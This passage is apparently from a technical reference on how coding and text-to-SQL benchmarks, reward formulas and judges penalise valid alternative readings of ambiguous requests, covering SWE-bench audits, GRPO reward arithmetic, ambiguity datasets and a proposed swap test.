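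Language models first turn the recording into a list of intents, the outcomes or information that the user wanted. Each intent has criteria for satisfying it and may have conditions for when the user would raise or drop it. In one session, the developer wanted a command to print its help text when someone gave it an argument without the right flag. A code review suggested adding a short hint, and the developer agreed, provided the change was small, so the hint became an intent with a condition. In a replay where the review didn't suggest a hint, the simulated user never asked for one.

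A criterion can require a particular approach only if the user asked for it or explicitly accepted it during the recorded session. Otherwise, its wording must allow equivalent approaches. A second model reviews the draft for criteria that are too specific, such as one that requires a particular function name.

The recording is still a kind of reference. Kim and colleagues assume that users accepted any outcome they didn't object to, although a user may have overlooked a problem or decided not to mention it. If the recorded agent left unrated films out of an average and the developer said nothing, that outcome could become a criterion. The rule protects different methods of reaching an outcome more than it protects different readings of what the outcome should be.

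For scoring, a language model writes a list of goals from the recording, and another judges which ones the new agent has met. The percentage of goals met, s, is then adjusted for the effort required of the user:

adjusted success = s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

Here n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. An unnecessary objection from the simulated user adds a message, so it can lower the score even if the judge accepts the agent's solution. If the real user sent three messages and the simulated user sends four, the score falls by a fifth.

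Kim and colleagues tested the simulator on 89 sessions. They replayed each session with one agent that repeated the actions the real user had objected to and another that avoided them. The agent that avoided them had a win rate of 66.3%, counting ties as half a win. With the three competing simulators, the rate was 50.6% to 55.6%, which was not significantly better than chance. This is good evidence that the simulated user responds to what the new agent does, but the test doesn't separately measure how often it accepts a correct solution that the real user never saw.

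The simulated user sometimes seems to ask for too much. In 52.2% of replays, it asked at least once for work that the real user had never requested, according to a language model's labels. In a separate study, 16 people replayed their own sessions and marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them, and 13% as not like them. Three said their simulated self kept insisting on things they would have let go.

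| Simulator | Source of the user's wishes | Likely reply to a working solution that differs | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColBench, programming | Reference function | None, because submitting the solution ends the conversation | Ten hidden tests |
| ColBench, web pages | Reference page | A description of the differences | Similarity to the reference page |
| SWE-DIVE | Task description and reference solution | Possibly a request to change it, depending on the role | The benchmark's original tests |
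| SWE-WhatIf | Recorded session | Acceptance, unless the real user asked for or accepted a specific approach | Goals from the recording and the number of messages |

The replies in the table are inferences from each design. None of the three papers submits a set of correct alternatives and counts how many are rejected.

### Tests written for one implementation

ColBench's programming tasks and SWE-DIVE both use tests to decide whether the final code is correct. This seems safer than comparing code with a reference, because a test runs the program and should accept any version that behaves correctly. But whoever writes a test often has one implementation in mind, and the test may depend on details of that implementation that aren't in the request.

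In SWE-bench, for example, each task comes from an issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the change that developers made to resolve it. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, while others check that existing features still work. The agent sees the issue but not the tests, and it has to pass all of them. The original developers wrote many of these tests to check their own change, not to grade other solutions.

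OpenAI had experienced engineers review the benchmark in 2024 and published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks meant to exclude unfair tests and unclear issues. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many unfair tests had survived. One task is to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, use Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a program that handles type hints correctly but uses a different name fails before its output is checked.

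The audit covered 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the benchmark. OpenAI chose the tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require implementation details that the issue doesn't state | 35.5% |
| Tests check extra functionality that the issue doesn't request | 18.8% |
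| Other faults | 5.1% |

The pyreverse task belongs in the first row. An example for the second row is a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, whose developers fixed three separate issues in one change. The task describes only one of the issues, but the tests cover all three. Agents often fixed the issue they were given but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI's summary describes all 59.4% as tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, although only the first two rows clearly fit that description. The figure also doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit left out the tasks that o3 solved reliably, and a capable model would keep failing tasks with unfair tests. If the other 362 tasks had no faults, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the 500. The real share could be higher, since the audit didn't examine those 362.

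A model can pass a test that depends on an unstated name if it has seen the original solution in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the project, Django, had added this parameter around version 4.1. The test rewarded knowledge of the reference solution, and a developer could easily mistake that knowledge for programming skill.

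OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Software agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. A parallel review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. The 445 tasks that the filter passed received no further review, so these figures exclude any faults it missed.

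Some tasks count as "broken" because a reasonable solution can fail. Their tests may be too strict about implementation details, or their prompts may omit requirements that the tests enforce or point towards the wrong behaviour. Other tasks count as broken because their tests check so little that an incomplete solution can pass. This last fault was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. If all of those tasks were among the ones judged broken, excluding them leaves 24.7% of the benchmark broken in the engineers' review and 23.3% in the agent-assisted one, a much smaller gap.

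Neither audit counts the tasks in which a request had two reasonable readings and the tests covered only one. Using a different function name is closer to writing the same reading another way, like a SQL query with its columns in another order. Project code also narrows the choice of readings, because nearby code may show how the project usually handles a case. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each project so that they could distinguish ambiguities the code could resolve from requirements that nobody could infer.

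Models can pass some broken tasks. If every broken task were impossible, the highest possible score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks would be between 66% and 73%, depending on the review, but the leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Tests that check too little probably explain some of the difference. In other cases, models may have inferred an unstated detail from the project or remembered the published solution, and a pass or fail result doesn't show which.

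## Turning agreement with the gold query into a reward

ColBench turns the result of its hidden tests into a reward for training. Text-to-SQL shows this step in more detail because researchers have published many reward formulas, most of which compare the model's query with a single gold query.

### Partial credit for running, and for similar results

Under execution match, most attempts at a hard question earn 0 and the model learns little from them, which *Think2SQL* (2025) describes as a particular problem for small models. Developers have responded with several kinds of partial credit. *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (2025) adds a single step:

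R = 1 if the query returns the gold result, 0.1 if it runs but returns something else, and 0 otherwise.

Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues class this reward as execution-only, which overlooks the middle case. *TRUST-SQL* (Jian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets the middle value at 0.2 for an agent that explores an unfamiliar database. *Reinforcing Code Generation* (Kulkarni and Srikumar, 2025) uses a much wider scale. A query loses 100 points if it fails to run and gains 1 if it runs. It can gain up to 100 more for overlap with the correct answer, and an exact match adds another 1,000. The paper uses only a recorded answer for each question and no gold SQL, but a recorded answer, like a gold query, reflects one reading of the question.

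*Think2SQL* measures the overlap between result tables in three ways: the share of the gold result's cells that the model's query returned, the share of the returned cells that belong to the gold result, and the ratio of the smaller result's size to the larger one's. The table below applies these formulas to the film request. In the gold query, the budget covers both genres. The wrong query is again the one that ignores genre.

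| Reward | Gold reading (A, C) | Thrillers-only reading (A, B, C) | Wrong query (A, C, E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution match | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 for a query that runs | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of gold cells returned | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of returned cells in the gold result | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ratio of result sizes | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Partial credit gives the valid alternative a score above 0, but the wrong query scores the same as the valid alternative in every row. The tie in the last two rows depends on the data, because each query happens to return one extra film. If the database contained ten cheap horror films instead of one, the valid alternative would return 12 films and score 0.17 in both rows, well below the wrong query. These rewards measure how far a result is from the gold result, so a valid reading can score lower than a mistake.

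*DualSQL* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) replaces ordinary execution match with a stricter comparison that accepts columns in any order, counts duplicate rows, and checks row order if the gold query specifies one. This removes some false rejections over layout and some accidental matches, but the thrillers-only query, a valid alternative, still scores 0.

### Overlap with the gold query itself

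Other rewards compare the text or structure of the two queries. Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-SQL*, list the tables and columns in the model's query P and the gold query Q, then calculate:

overlap(P, Q) = |items(P) ∩ items(Q)| / |items(P) ∪ items(Q)|

They apply the same formula to bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring words or symbols. A language model also acts as a judge, comparing each query that failed execution match with the gold query. The full reward is:

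R = 3 × execution match + 2 × judge's score + syntax + table and column overlap + bigram overlap + format

The syntax term rewards a query that runs, and the format term rewards a response with the required layout.

Suppose a user asks for the titles of films from 2019, and the database records both a release year and a production year. The annotator chose the release year. All three queries below begin with `SELECT title FROM films WHERE` but return different films. The total leaves out the judge's score.

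| Condition | Execution match | Table and column overlap | Bigram overlap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `release_year = 2019` (gold) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| `production_year = 2019` (valid alternative) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 3.06 |
| `release_year >= 2019` (wrong) | 0 | 1 | 0.56 | 3.56 |

The wrong query includes every later film, but it scores half a point more than the valid alternative because it uses the annotator's column. Execution match would have given both 0. The judge could reverse this order, but it also uses the gold query, and its rubric includes structural similarity. *ReEx-SQL* (2025) uses a simpler overlap term, the share of the gold query's tables and columns that appear in the model's query. This term gives the valid alternative 0.67 and the wrong query 1.

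Developers use these terms because they raise scores. In an ablation by Pourreza and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with execution match and the format term reached 62.32% on BIRD's development set. The full reward raised this to 64.01%, a difference of about 26 questions. Adding the bigram term increased accuracy by 0.65 points, or about ten questions, and bigram overlap with the gold queries by 3.9 points, which shows that the model learned to write more like the annotators. Some of the extra matches may have come from better SQL and others from choosing the annotators' columns. Accuracy can't distinguish between the two because it is measured against the same kind of gold query.

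Graph matching avoids some of the dependence on wording. Weng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Reward-SQL*, convert each query into a tree of operations, such as filtering rows and joining tables. The conversion removes many superficial differences. A small neural network then represents the trees as vectors, and the distance d between them determines the reward:

R = −1 for a syntax error, −0.6 if the conversion fails, and max(0, 1 − d) otherwise.

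The network learned from pairs of SQL queries to estimate whether two queries do the same thing. Unlike execution match, it can distinguish `age > 34` from `age >= 34` when the database contains nobody aged 34. It is also faster, taking 0.023 seconds per query compared with 1.088 seconds for execution. But queries for two different readings are supposed to do different things, so even a perfectly accurate network would give the valid alternative less than full credit.

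*Progress-SQL* rewards movement towards the gold query over several attempts. Its alignment score F averages structural similarity and bigram overlap, and the reward depends on:

Δ = F(final query) − F(first query)

The model receives a reward proportional to Δ when Δ is positive, and a penalty when Δ is zero or negative. Between attempts, a program compares the model's query with the gold query and reports which clauses differ. If the model starts with the production year and keeps it, Δ is 0 and the model receives the penalty. If it switches to the release year, its bigram overlap rises from 0.56 to 1 and it receives a reward. This resembles NL-EDIT's progress measure, except that the score is used to train the model, not only to evaluate it.

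### Why the most common reading earns the most

Consider a type of request with several valid readings and nothing to indicate which one the annotator chose. Let qᵢ be the probability that the annotator chose reading i, and pᵢ the probability that the model answers with it. Under execution match, the model earns 1 when the two choices agree, so its expected reward is:

E[R] = Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ

This is an average of the qᵢ, weighted by the model's probabilities. Its maximum is the largest qᵢ, which it reaches when the model always gives the most common reading, as in the earlier example of annotators split 70 to 30.

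Most training methods also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Weng and colleagues write the objective as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities have changed. For rewards of 0 and 1, treating each reading as a single possible answer, the best probabilities are:

pᵢ ∝ pᵢ(start) × exp(qᵢ/β)

The penalty therefore leaves some probability on the minority reading, but perhaps very little. Kulkarni and Srikumar set β to 0.04. If the readings split 70/30 and the model initially chose each one half the time, the odds in favour of the majority reading become e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. Their method rescales the rewards, so this only illustrates the size of the effect.

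If all the qᵢ are equal, however, every mixture of the valid readings earns the same expected reward, so there is no general preference to learn. With the penalty, the best policy is to keep the starting model's mixture. But a finite dataset can still favour one reading by chance. If annotators tossed a coin to choose between two readings for each of 20 requests, there would be an 82% chance of an uneven split. The model could learn that accidental majority or memorise the individual requests, and neither would help with the next user.

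Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues provide a way to describe the absence of a signal. They define a reward's sensitivity to a type of error as the difference in average reward between queries with and without it:

RES(R, e) = |E[R | error e] − E[R | no error e]|

They prove that when this is zero, standard training has no systematic signal for removing the error. To a first approximation, the error's frequency then drifts only through sampling noise, which grows with the square root of the number of updates rather than in proportion to it. The choice between two equally common readings behaves the same way, although neither reading is an error.

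Under these rewards, a model would usually score lower by asking which reading the user meant than by guessing. *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* gives a question 0 because it isn't a query that runs, while any wrong query that runs gets 0.1. Listing both queries doesn't help, because the check expects one result. Nor does combining them into a single query. For the film request, the combined result is A, B and C, which is the same as the thrillers-only answer.

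The rule has an exception when the gold answer is a sentence. *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL* (2026) rewards a reply in ordinary language if the annotator also recorded one, and compares the two using embeddings (vectors that represent meaning). So a model can earn a reward for asking a clarifying question, but only on requests that an annotator marked as needing something other than SQL. If the annotator wrote a query for the film request, a clarifying question still fails.

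Rewards can also favour keeping several readings. *DualSQL* first selects the relevant tables and columns and then writes the query. For the request about films from 2019, selecting exactly the annotator's columns earns 1, selecting both year columns earns 0.9, and selecting only the other year column earns 0.7. If annotators use the more common column with probability q, always selecting that column earns 0.7 + 0.3q on average, so selecting both earns more whenever q is below two-thirds. But the second stage still has to write one query, and a query that doesn't match the gold result earns at most 0.1, for correct formatting.

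### Eight attempts at the film request

Many recent systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to the same request and compares their rewards. Kulkarni and Srikumar give the comparison in its simplest form:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, Aᵢ, is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The objective that Pourreza and colleagues use is:

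J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

G is the number of answers, and ρᵢ is answer i's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. Clipping limits the incentive for a large change in one step, and the last term penalizes moving away from the starting model.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the film request. Four apply the budget to both genres, as the annotator did. Three apply it only to thrillers, which is also a valid reading, and one ignores genre, which is wrong. The four that match the gold query get a reward of 1 and the other four get 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each match gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. The update therefore penalizes each valid alternative as much as the wrong query, and the valid alternatives account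 for three-quarters of the negative advantage.

Adding 0.1 for a query that runs doesn't change these advantages. All eight queries run, so there are still only two reward values, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. Kulkarni and Srikumar compare just two answers at a time, so any difference between the two rewards becomes +1 and −1, whether the gap was 1,000 points or one.

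The results change somewhat over many similar requests, because the annotator sometimes chooses the other reading. If the thrillers-only query were the gold query, three attempts would match, the mean would be 0.375, and the standard deviation would be about 0.48. The last column below weights the two cases by a 70/30 split among annotators.

| Attempts | Gold query covers both genres | Gold query covers thrillers only | Average at 70/30 |
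|---|---|---|---|
| 4 apply the budget to both genres | +1.00 | −0.77 | +0.47 |
| 3 apply the budget to thrillers only | −1.00 | +1.29 | −0.31 |
| 1 ignores genre | −1.00 | −0.77 | −0.93 |

On average, the wrong query gets about three times as much downward pressure as the minority reading, because no annotator ever chooses it. So training can learn that the wrong query is worse. It still pushes the minority reading down, and this continues as the model changes. In a group that contains only the two valid readings, the average advantage of one reading is:

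(2q − 1) × √((1 − p)/p)

where p is its share of the attempts and q is the probability that the annotator chose it. The sign depends only on whether q is above one half, so the majority reading always gains.

Pourreza and colleagues write that GRPO "naturally accommodates the inherent ambiguities" of translating language into SQL because it generates several candidates. Those candidates can reflect different readings, but the reward compares them all with the same gold query, which discourages variety, as the calculation above shows.

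If none of the eight attempts matches the gold query, execution match gives them all 0. The advantages are then also 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. This can happen when the annotator chose a very unusual reading, when the question is too hard, or when the gold query is wrong. For *DualSQL*, Chen and colleagues dropped 466 training questions that a stronger model had failed to solve in 32 attempts. They then examined these questions by hand and returned corrected versions of 384 to the training data.

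Overlap terms can turn a harmless group like this into a misleading one. Suppose four attempts at the 2019 request use the production year and four use `release_year >= 2019`. With the totals calculated earlier, the four valid production-year queries get an advantage of −1 and the four wrong queries get +1. The update then shifts probability from the valid query to the wrong one. Of the reward terms, only the judge's score might prevent this.

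### Learned reward models

A reward model trained on gold labels can score a query without receiving the gold query. Weng and colleagues built one as a baseline, using pairs of queries for the same question x. One query in each pair, y⁺, returned the gold result, while the other, y⁻, failed or returned something else. The model learns to give the first a higher score r by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

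loss = −Σ log [ exp r(x, y⁺) / (exp r(x, y⁺) + exp r(x, y⁻)) ]

If the pairs compare the two readings of requests like the film request, and annotators chose one reading 70% of the time and the other 30%, the best-fitting scores differ by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Tritto and colleagues' scorer instead predicts the probability of a match, so it would ideally give the two readings 0.7 and 0.3. Both models learn how often annotators choose each reading.

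Such a model scores the valid alternative above the wrong query within a single group. For the eight attempts, rewards of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 produce advantages of +0.93 for the majority reading, −0.64 for the minority reading and −1.82 for the wrong query. Execution match would give a positive advantage only to the reading the annotator chose for that request, and a negative one to the rest. The learned reward removes this variation between annotators, but its expected value over the valid readings is still Σ pᵢqᵢ, so the incentive to give the majority reading every time is the same.

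Weng and colleagues compare both kinds of reward on the same starting models. The results below are test-suite accuracies averaged over Spider and BIRD. Test-suite accuracy checks a query against the gold query on several versions of a database.

| Training | 1.3-billion-parameter model | 6.7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 35.52% | 45.38% |
| Plus learned reward, no gold query as input | 37.81% | 45.11% |
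| Plus execution-based reward | 41.25% | 49.16% |
| Plus graph matching | 41.90% | 49.29% |

The learned reward clearly produced less agreement with gold queries, and on the larger model it slightly reduced accuracy. Weng and colleagues built it from a small language model with 1.3 billion parameters, so a stronger one might do better. The comparison also favours rewards that receive the gold query, since the final test uses gold queries. A reward model that gave full credit to every valid reading could score worse on this test but be more useful to people. Graph matching's small lead over the execution-based reward came entirely from Spider; on BIRD, graph matching did slightly worse with both models.

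*Reward-SQL* (2025) uses a learned model to score intermediate steps of a query, both during training and when the finished system generates an answer. If the scores reflect annotators' choices, the majority reading can score higher at both stages. A builder could check for this by comparing the model's scores on queries for two readings that people judge equally reasonable.

### When the annotator's intent is a fair target

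A supporter of the single gold query could object that real users don't mean two things at once. The person who asked for films from 2019 meant either the release year or the production year, and a list based on the other would not have helped. On this view, the other reading should get a reward of 0, because a good assistant has to work out what the user wants.

This defence works when the model can find out which reading is intended. The probabilities qᵢ depend on everything available to the model, including the request, any accompanying notes and the conversation so far. Text-to-SQL systems sometimes receive such notes as external knowledge. If a note defines a film's year as its release year, q is close to 1 for that reading, and a query on the production year is a mistake. A simulated user's answer in ColBench or nearby code in a software project can have the same effect. The single-answer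 reward then teaches the model to look for this information and use it.

When nothing reveals which reading the annotator intended, if any, the model can only guess. Penalizing wrong guesses can teach it only how often annotators choose each reading. Those frequencies can still help a system that must answer immediately with one query. If 70% of users mean the release year, always using it satisfies more people than any other policy. But it fails the other 30% without warning, and it works only if users resemble annotators. If most annotators meant the release year but only 40% of users did, the other reading would satisfy more users.

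Intent can also be easier to discover in training than in use. Pourreza and colleagues shorten the list of tables and columns before giving it to their model, and during training they add every table and column in the gold query. For the 2019 request, a shortened list might include the release year but not the production year, which would remove the ambiguity. After training, no gold query is available to guide the selection. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.66% on BIRD when given the correct tables and columns, but 64.01% when another model selected them. Ordinary selection errors probably explain much of this gap, but the correct list can also reveal which of two plausible columns the annotator used. The clause-by-clause feedback in *Progress-SQL* also reveals the annotator's reading during training, and a real user would have to supply that information later.

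Data cleaning only partly addresses the problem of noisy and ambiguous questions. Citing such questions in BIRD, Pourreza and colleagues removed training examples that two language models both flagged as incorrect, which reduced the set from 9,428 to 8,026. This kind of filter could easily keep an ambiguous question with a sensible gold query, because the question isn't incorrect.

The experiments by Pourreza and colleagues and by Weng and colleagues vary the form of the reward but keep one gold query per question. They show which rewards produce more agreement with annotators, but they don't isolate the effect of having only one reference. A direct test would train the same model twice on the same ambiguous requests, with the same settings and number of attempts. One run would reward only the annotator's query, and the other would reward a correct query for any recorded reading. Researchers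 could then count how often each model gives the minority reading and how often its answer fits no reading.

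## Testing whether feedback rejects valid readings

A developer can test whether a reward, judge or simulated user penalizes valid alternatives by submitting queries for different readings of one request and recording the verdicts. This takes less compute than training a model twice to find out. It requires requests that have at least two written readings, with a query for each.

### Datasets with more than one recorded reading

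AMBROSIA contains 1,277 ambiguous questions with two or three readings each, and every reading has an unambiguous rewording and a SQL query. The 501 scope questions depend on words such as "each". For example, "What activities does each gym offer?" could mean the activities that all gyms share or a separate list per gym. The 362 attachment questions are ambiguous in the same way as the film request. The other 414 are vague, such as "Who issued CD Special?", where the answer could be a bank, a branch or both.

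Saparina and Lapata built the databases around these ambiguities. A language model proposed suitable concepts, such as several gyms with a class in common, and they kept 881 of its 1,883 proposals. The model then generated 846 databases, in which most tables have only three to five rows, and people wrote the questions and rewordings. Saparina and Lapata ran the queries to check that the readings of each question returned non-empty, distinct results. The questions sound natural, but their ambiguity is deliberate, so AMBROSIA can be used to test how a judge treats ambiguity but not to estimate how often real users' requests are ambiguous.

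When the dataset came out in 2024, the best model tested, Llama 3-70B, found only 30.7% of the recorded readings of ambiguous questions, even though it was instructed to write a query for every reading. It found all the readings for only 1.9% of the questions. When it answered an attachment question correctly, it chose the reading that applies the condition to the whole list 98.2% of the time. A judge built on a similar model may also favor that reading, so a test should check for this.

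Later systems do much better. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that IntentRL, the reward-trained system from *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, reached 82.4% recall on the ambiguous test questions. The paper's own system, AIR, needs no training. It uses one prompt to propose the most likely reading and another to look for a different one, and a program keeps both if their queries return different results. On 440 test questions, 131 of them ambiguous, AIR returned exactly the recorded set of answers 49.1% of the time, compared with 20.2% for IntentRL, which always writes five queries.

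AmbiQT is larger but more artificial. Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity*, started from Spider and changed the schemas so that each question had two valid queries:

| Change to the schema | Questions |
|---|---|
| Replace a column with two columns that have similar names | 1,240 |
| Give a table two alternative names | 1,417 |
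| Copy a column into a separate table, so that a join may be necessary | 288 |
| Add a table of precomputed totals or averages | 101 |

At release, all the systems that Bhaskar and colleagues tested, including ChatGPT, rarely produced both queries among their top five. In one example, the five outputs varied the grouping and misspelled a column name but never used the other valid column. Yin and colleagues report that IntentRL now finds both answers for 52.5% of questions in a validation set, and that AIR finds both for 43.9%.

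Some of AmbiQT's pairs are, in the sense used here, one reading written in two ways. Saparina and Lapata criticise AmbiQT for copying and renaming tables, which duplicates information. If two tables hold the same rows, a user has no reason to care which one a query reads. The join and precomputed-total pairs should also return the same result in any consistent database, because a stored average should equal the calculated one. A developer could turn the column and table pairs into different readings by giving the two versions different contents, but would then have to check that the question still fits both.

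*TACO* (Deng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) records only one answer per question, so it is less suitable for this test than its title, which mentions ambiguous queries, suggests. The dataset has 1,500 questions collected from a Beijing city data service and another 13,000 generated from Chinese and American open data. The ambiguity is mostly vague wording and unnamed sources, and 87.6% of the real questions mention no table or database. In one, a resident complains about pollution from a repair shop and asks for monitoring data on businesses in the area. The gold query returns two pollutants for all dates, although the resident specified neither the pollutants nor the dates. A query limited to the past year might serve the resident just as well.

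The generated questions are less natural. One published example matches school districts in Washington State with community areas in Chicago by name, to study health and school results. People checked 240 generated pairs and found that 80.5% were correct, 14% needed a minor fix and 5.5% were wrong. Eleven systems scored between 5% and 15% on TACO at release. Finding the right tables among thousands is hard in itself, so these scores don't show how many failures were valid alternatives. TACO can't test whether feedback rejects other readings until somebody adds them.

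The most realistic pairs come from *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which uses six existing databases unchanged. GPT-4.1 proposed questions, and the researchers selected and revised them, then wrote out the valid readings and queries. One question is how many GitHub issues "are opened in 2025", which may or may not include reopened ones. Each question took about two and a half hours to annotate, which is why the dataset has only 101 questions, with 413 queries in total. The researchers also set conventions for matters such as rounding and ties, so that these don't count as ambiguities in every question.

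### The swap test

The swap test is a procedure assembled for this reference, not a published benchmark. For each question with two recorded readings:

1. Make the query for one reading the gold query and submit the query for the other.
2. Exchange the two queries and repeat.
3. For each gold query, submit a reformulation that means the same thing.
4. For each gold query, submit a query that fits neither reading.

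The film request already has a query of each kind: the two budget readings, the reformulation with `genre IN ('Horror', 'Thriller')`, and the wrong query that filters on `budget = 20` alone. Fair feedback should reject only the wrong query.

The main result is the valid-alternative rejection rate:

rejection rate = valid alternatives rejected / valid alternatives submitted

The following counts are fictional. They describe two judges tested on 200 questions, with each reading serving once as the gold query.

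| Submitted query | Trials | Strict judge rejects | Lenient judge rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid alternative | 400 | 260 (65%) | 60 (15%) |
| Reformulation of the gold query | 400 | 20 (5%) | 8 (2%) |
| Wrong query | 400 | 380 (95%) | 180 (45%) |

The strict judge rejects 65% of the valid alternatives but accepts nearly all the reformulations, so it is reacting to the different reading and not merely to unfamiliar SQL. The lenient judge rejects only 15% of the valid alternatives, but it also accepts more than half of the wrong queries. The wrong queries are a necessary control because, without them, a judge that approved everything would get a perfect score.

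The exchange in step 2 shows whether a judge's verdicts depend on the gold query or on a bias toward one reading. Suppose the strict judge rejects the alternative in both directions for 100 questions, in one direction for 60, and in neither for 40, which gives the 260 rejections in the table. For the 100 questions, its verdict changes with the gold query. For the 60, it accepts one reading even when the other is gold, which suggests a bias toward that reading. If most of those 60 are attachment questions and the judge nearly always favours applying the condition to the whole list, it has the same bias as Llama 3-70B.

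The two trials for each question aren't independent, so a developer should calculate uncertainty over the 200 questions rather than the 400 trials. With this pattern of rejections, the 95% interval is 65% plus or minus about 5 percentage points.

AMBROSIA's rewordings allow a harder control. One of them asks for all horror films, and for thrillers with a budget of 20 million. A query that applies the budget to both genres matches one valid reading of the original request but is wrong for this rewording. A judge that accepts the query in both cases is probably not sensitive enough to the question's wording. AIR made this mistake when it proposed applying the budget to both genres for the reworded request.

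People should still check the queries marked wrong, because even a dataset with several readings per question can miss some. One AMBROSIA question asks for lobbies or terraces that can "accommodate 500 people", and the gold query requires a size of exactly 500. AIR's query used 500 or more, which is surely what most people mean. (It also differed by applying the limit only to lobbies.) Yin and colleagues point out that strict matching gives such plausible interpretations no credit.

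The same procedure works for other kinds of feedback with small changes. If a simulator writes comments, a request to change what the query returns counts as a rejection. The correction simulator of Yan, Srivastava and colleagues would probably fail the reformulation control too, since it can't approve anything. If a reward gives partial credit, the developer can check whether the valid alternative scores as high as the gold query, and whether it at least scores higher than the wrong one. For a scorer that never receives the gold query, swapping the queries changes nothing, so the developer submits each query once and compares the scores.

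### Why the rows in the database matter

The result of the swap test for execution match follows from its definition. If Q₁ and Q₂ implement the two readings and return different rows on database D, then

EX(Q₂, Q₁, D) = 0 and EX(Q₁, Q₂, D) = 0.

The rejection rate is therefore 100% on any set of pairs whose results differ. AMBROSIA guarantees that the results differ, so a developer can state the rate without running anything.

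If both queries return the same results, as in the film example without film B, execution match accepts both and the rejection rate is 0%. If 30% of the pairs in a test set happened to return identical results, execution match would appear to reject only 70% of valid alternatives. The rate would be lower because of the rows in the databases, not because the metric was more tolerant.

A developer should run all the queries before the test and keep only pairs of readings that return different results. The wrong query should also return a different result from both readings, or execution match may accept it by accident. If no row separates two readings, the developer can add one like film B, or use the search tool of Klopfenstein and colleagues.

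AIR discards readings that return the same result on the current database. That makes sense when deciding whether to interrupt a user, because the answer would be the same either way. It is less suitable for building training data, because a model that learns only one of the readings may later use it on a database where the results differ.

### Language-model judges shown the gold query

A language-model judge can read the question, so it can in principle recognise a valid alternative that execution match must reject. In practice, its judgement depends heavily on the prompt's instructions for using the gold query.

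*LLM-SQL-Solver* (2023) prompts a model to judge whether two queries are equivalent. On Spider, its verdicts agreed with execution match 76% to 90% of the time, which the paper presents as encouraging. But that agreement is a poor reason to use the judge on ambiguous questions, because queries that express different readings are not equivalent. A judge that answers this prompt correctly will therefore reject every valid alternative.

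FLEX, another judge, receives more context and decides whether the submitted query is adequate, but it still compares that query with the gold query. Pei and colleagues tested both judges against the expert verdicts they had collected for ROSE. The counts below are derived from their published accuracy and F1 scores, which imply that the experts accepted 426 of the 585 queries and rejected 159. All the language-model judges in the table used OpenAI's o3.

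| Judge | Role of the gold query | Correct queries rejected | Wrong queries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution match | Its result must match | 255 (60%) | 3 (2%) |
| LLM-SQL-Solver | The submitted query must be equivalent | 339 (80%) | 0 |
| FLEX | Comparison, with the question as context | 119 (28%) | 4 (3%) |
| ROSE, first stage only | The judging model doesn't see it | 26 (6%) | 59 (37%) |
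| ROSE, both stages | Evidence against an approval | 39 (9%) | 9 (6%) |

FLEX rejects far fewer correct queries than execution match, but still more than a quarter of them. Without the gold query, ROSE's first stage rejects only 6% of correct queries, but it approves 37% of wrong ones. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of o3, it approves 55% of wrong queries. Using such a judge as a source of reward would be risky, since training would favour any type of wrong query it regularly approved.

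Adding the second stage to ROSE removes 50 of the 59 wrong approvals but adds 13 rejections of correct queries. This is good evidence that the gold query can improve a judge's verdicts even when the judge isn't required to follow it. The prompts also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the gold query's role.

The percentages for correct queries combine other readings with reformulations and correct answers to questions whose gold query was wrong, so they don't measure how often a judge rejects valid alternative readings. Pei and colleagues confirmed only 52 of the 585 questions as ambiguous, so a judge could reject every valid alternative among those and still have a respectable overall score.

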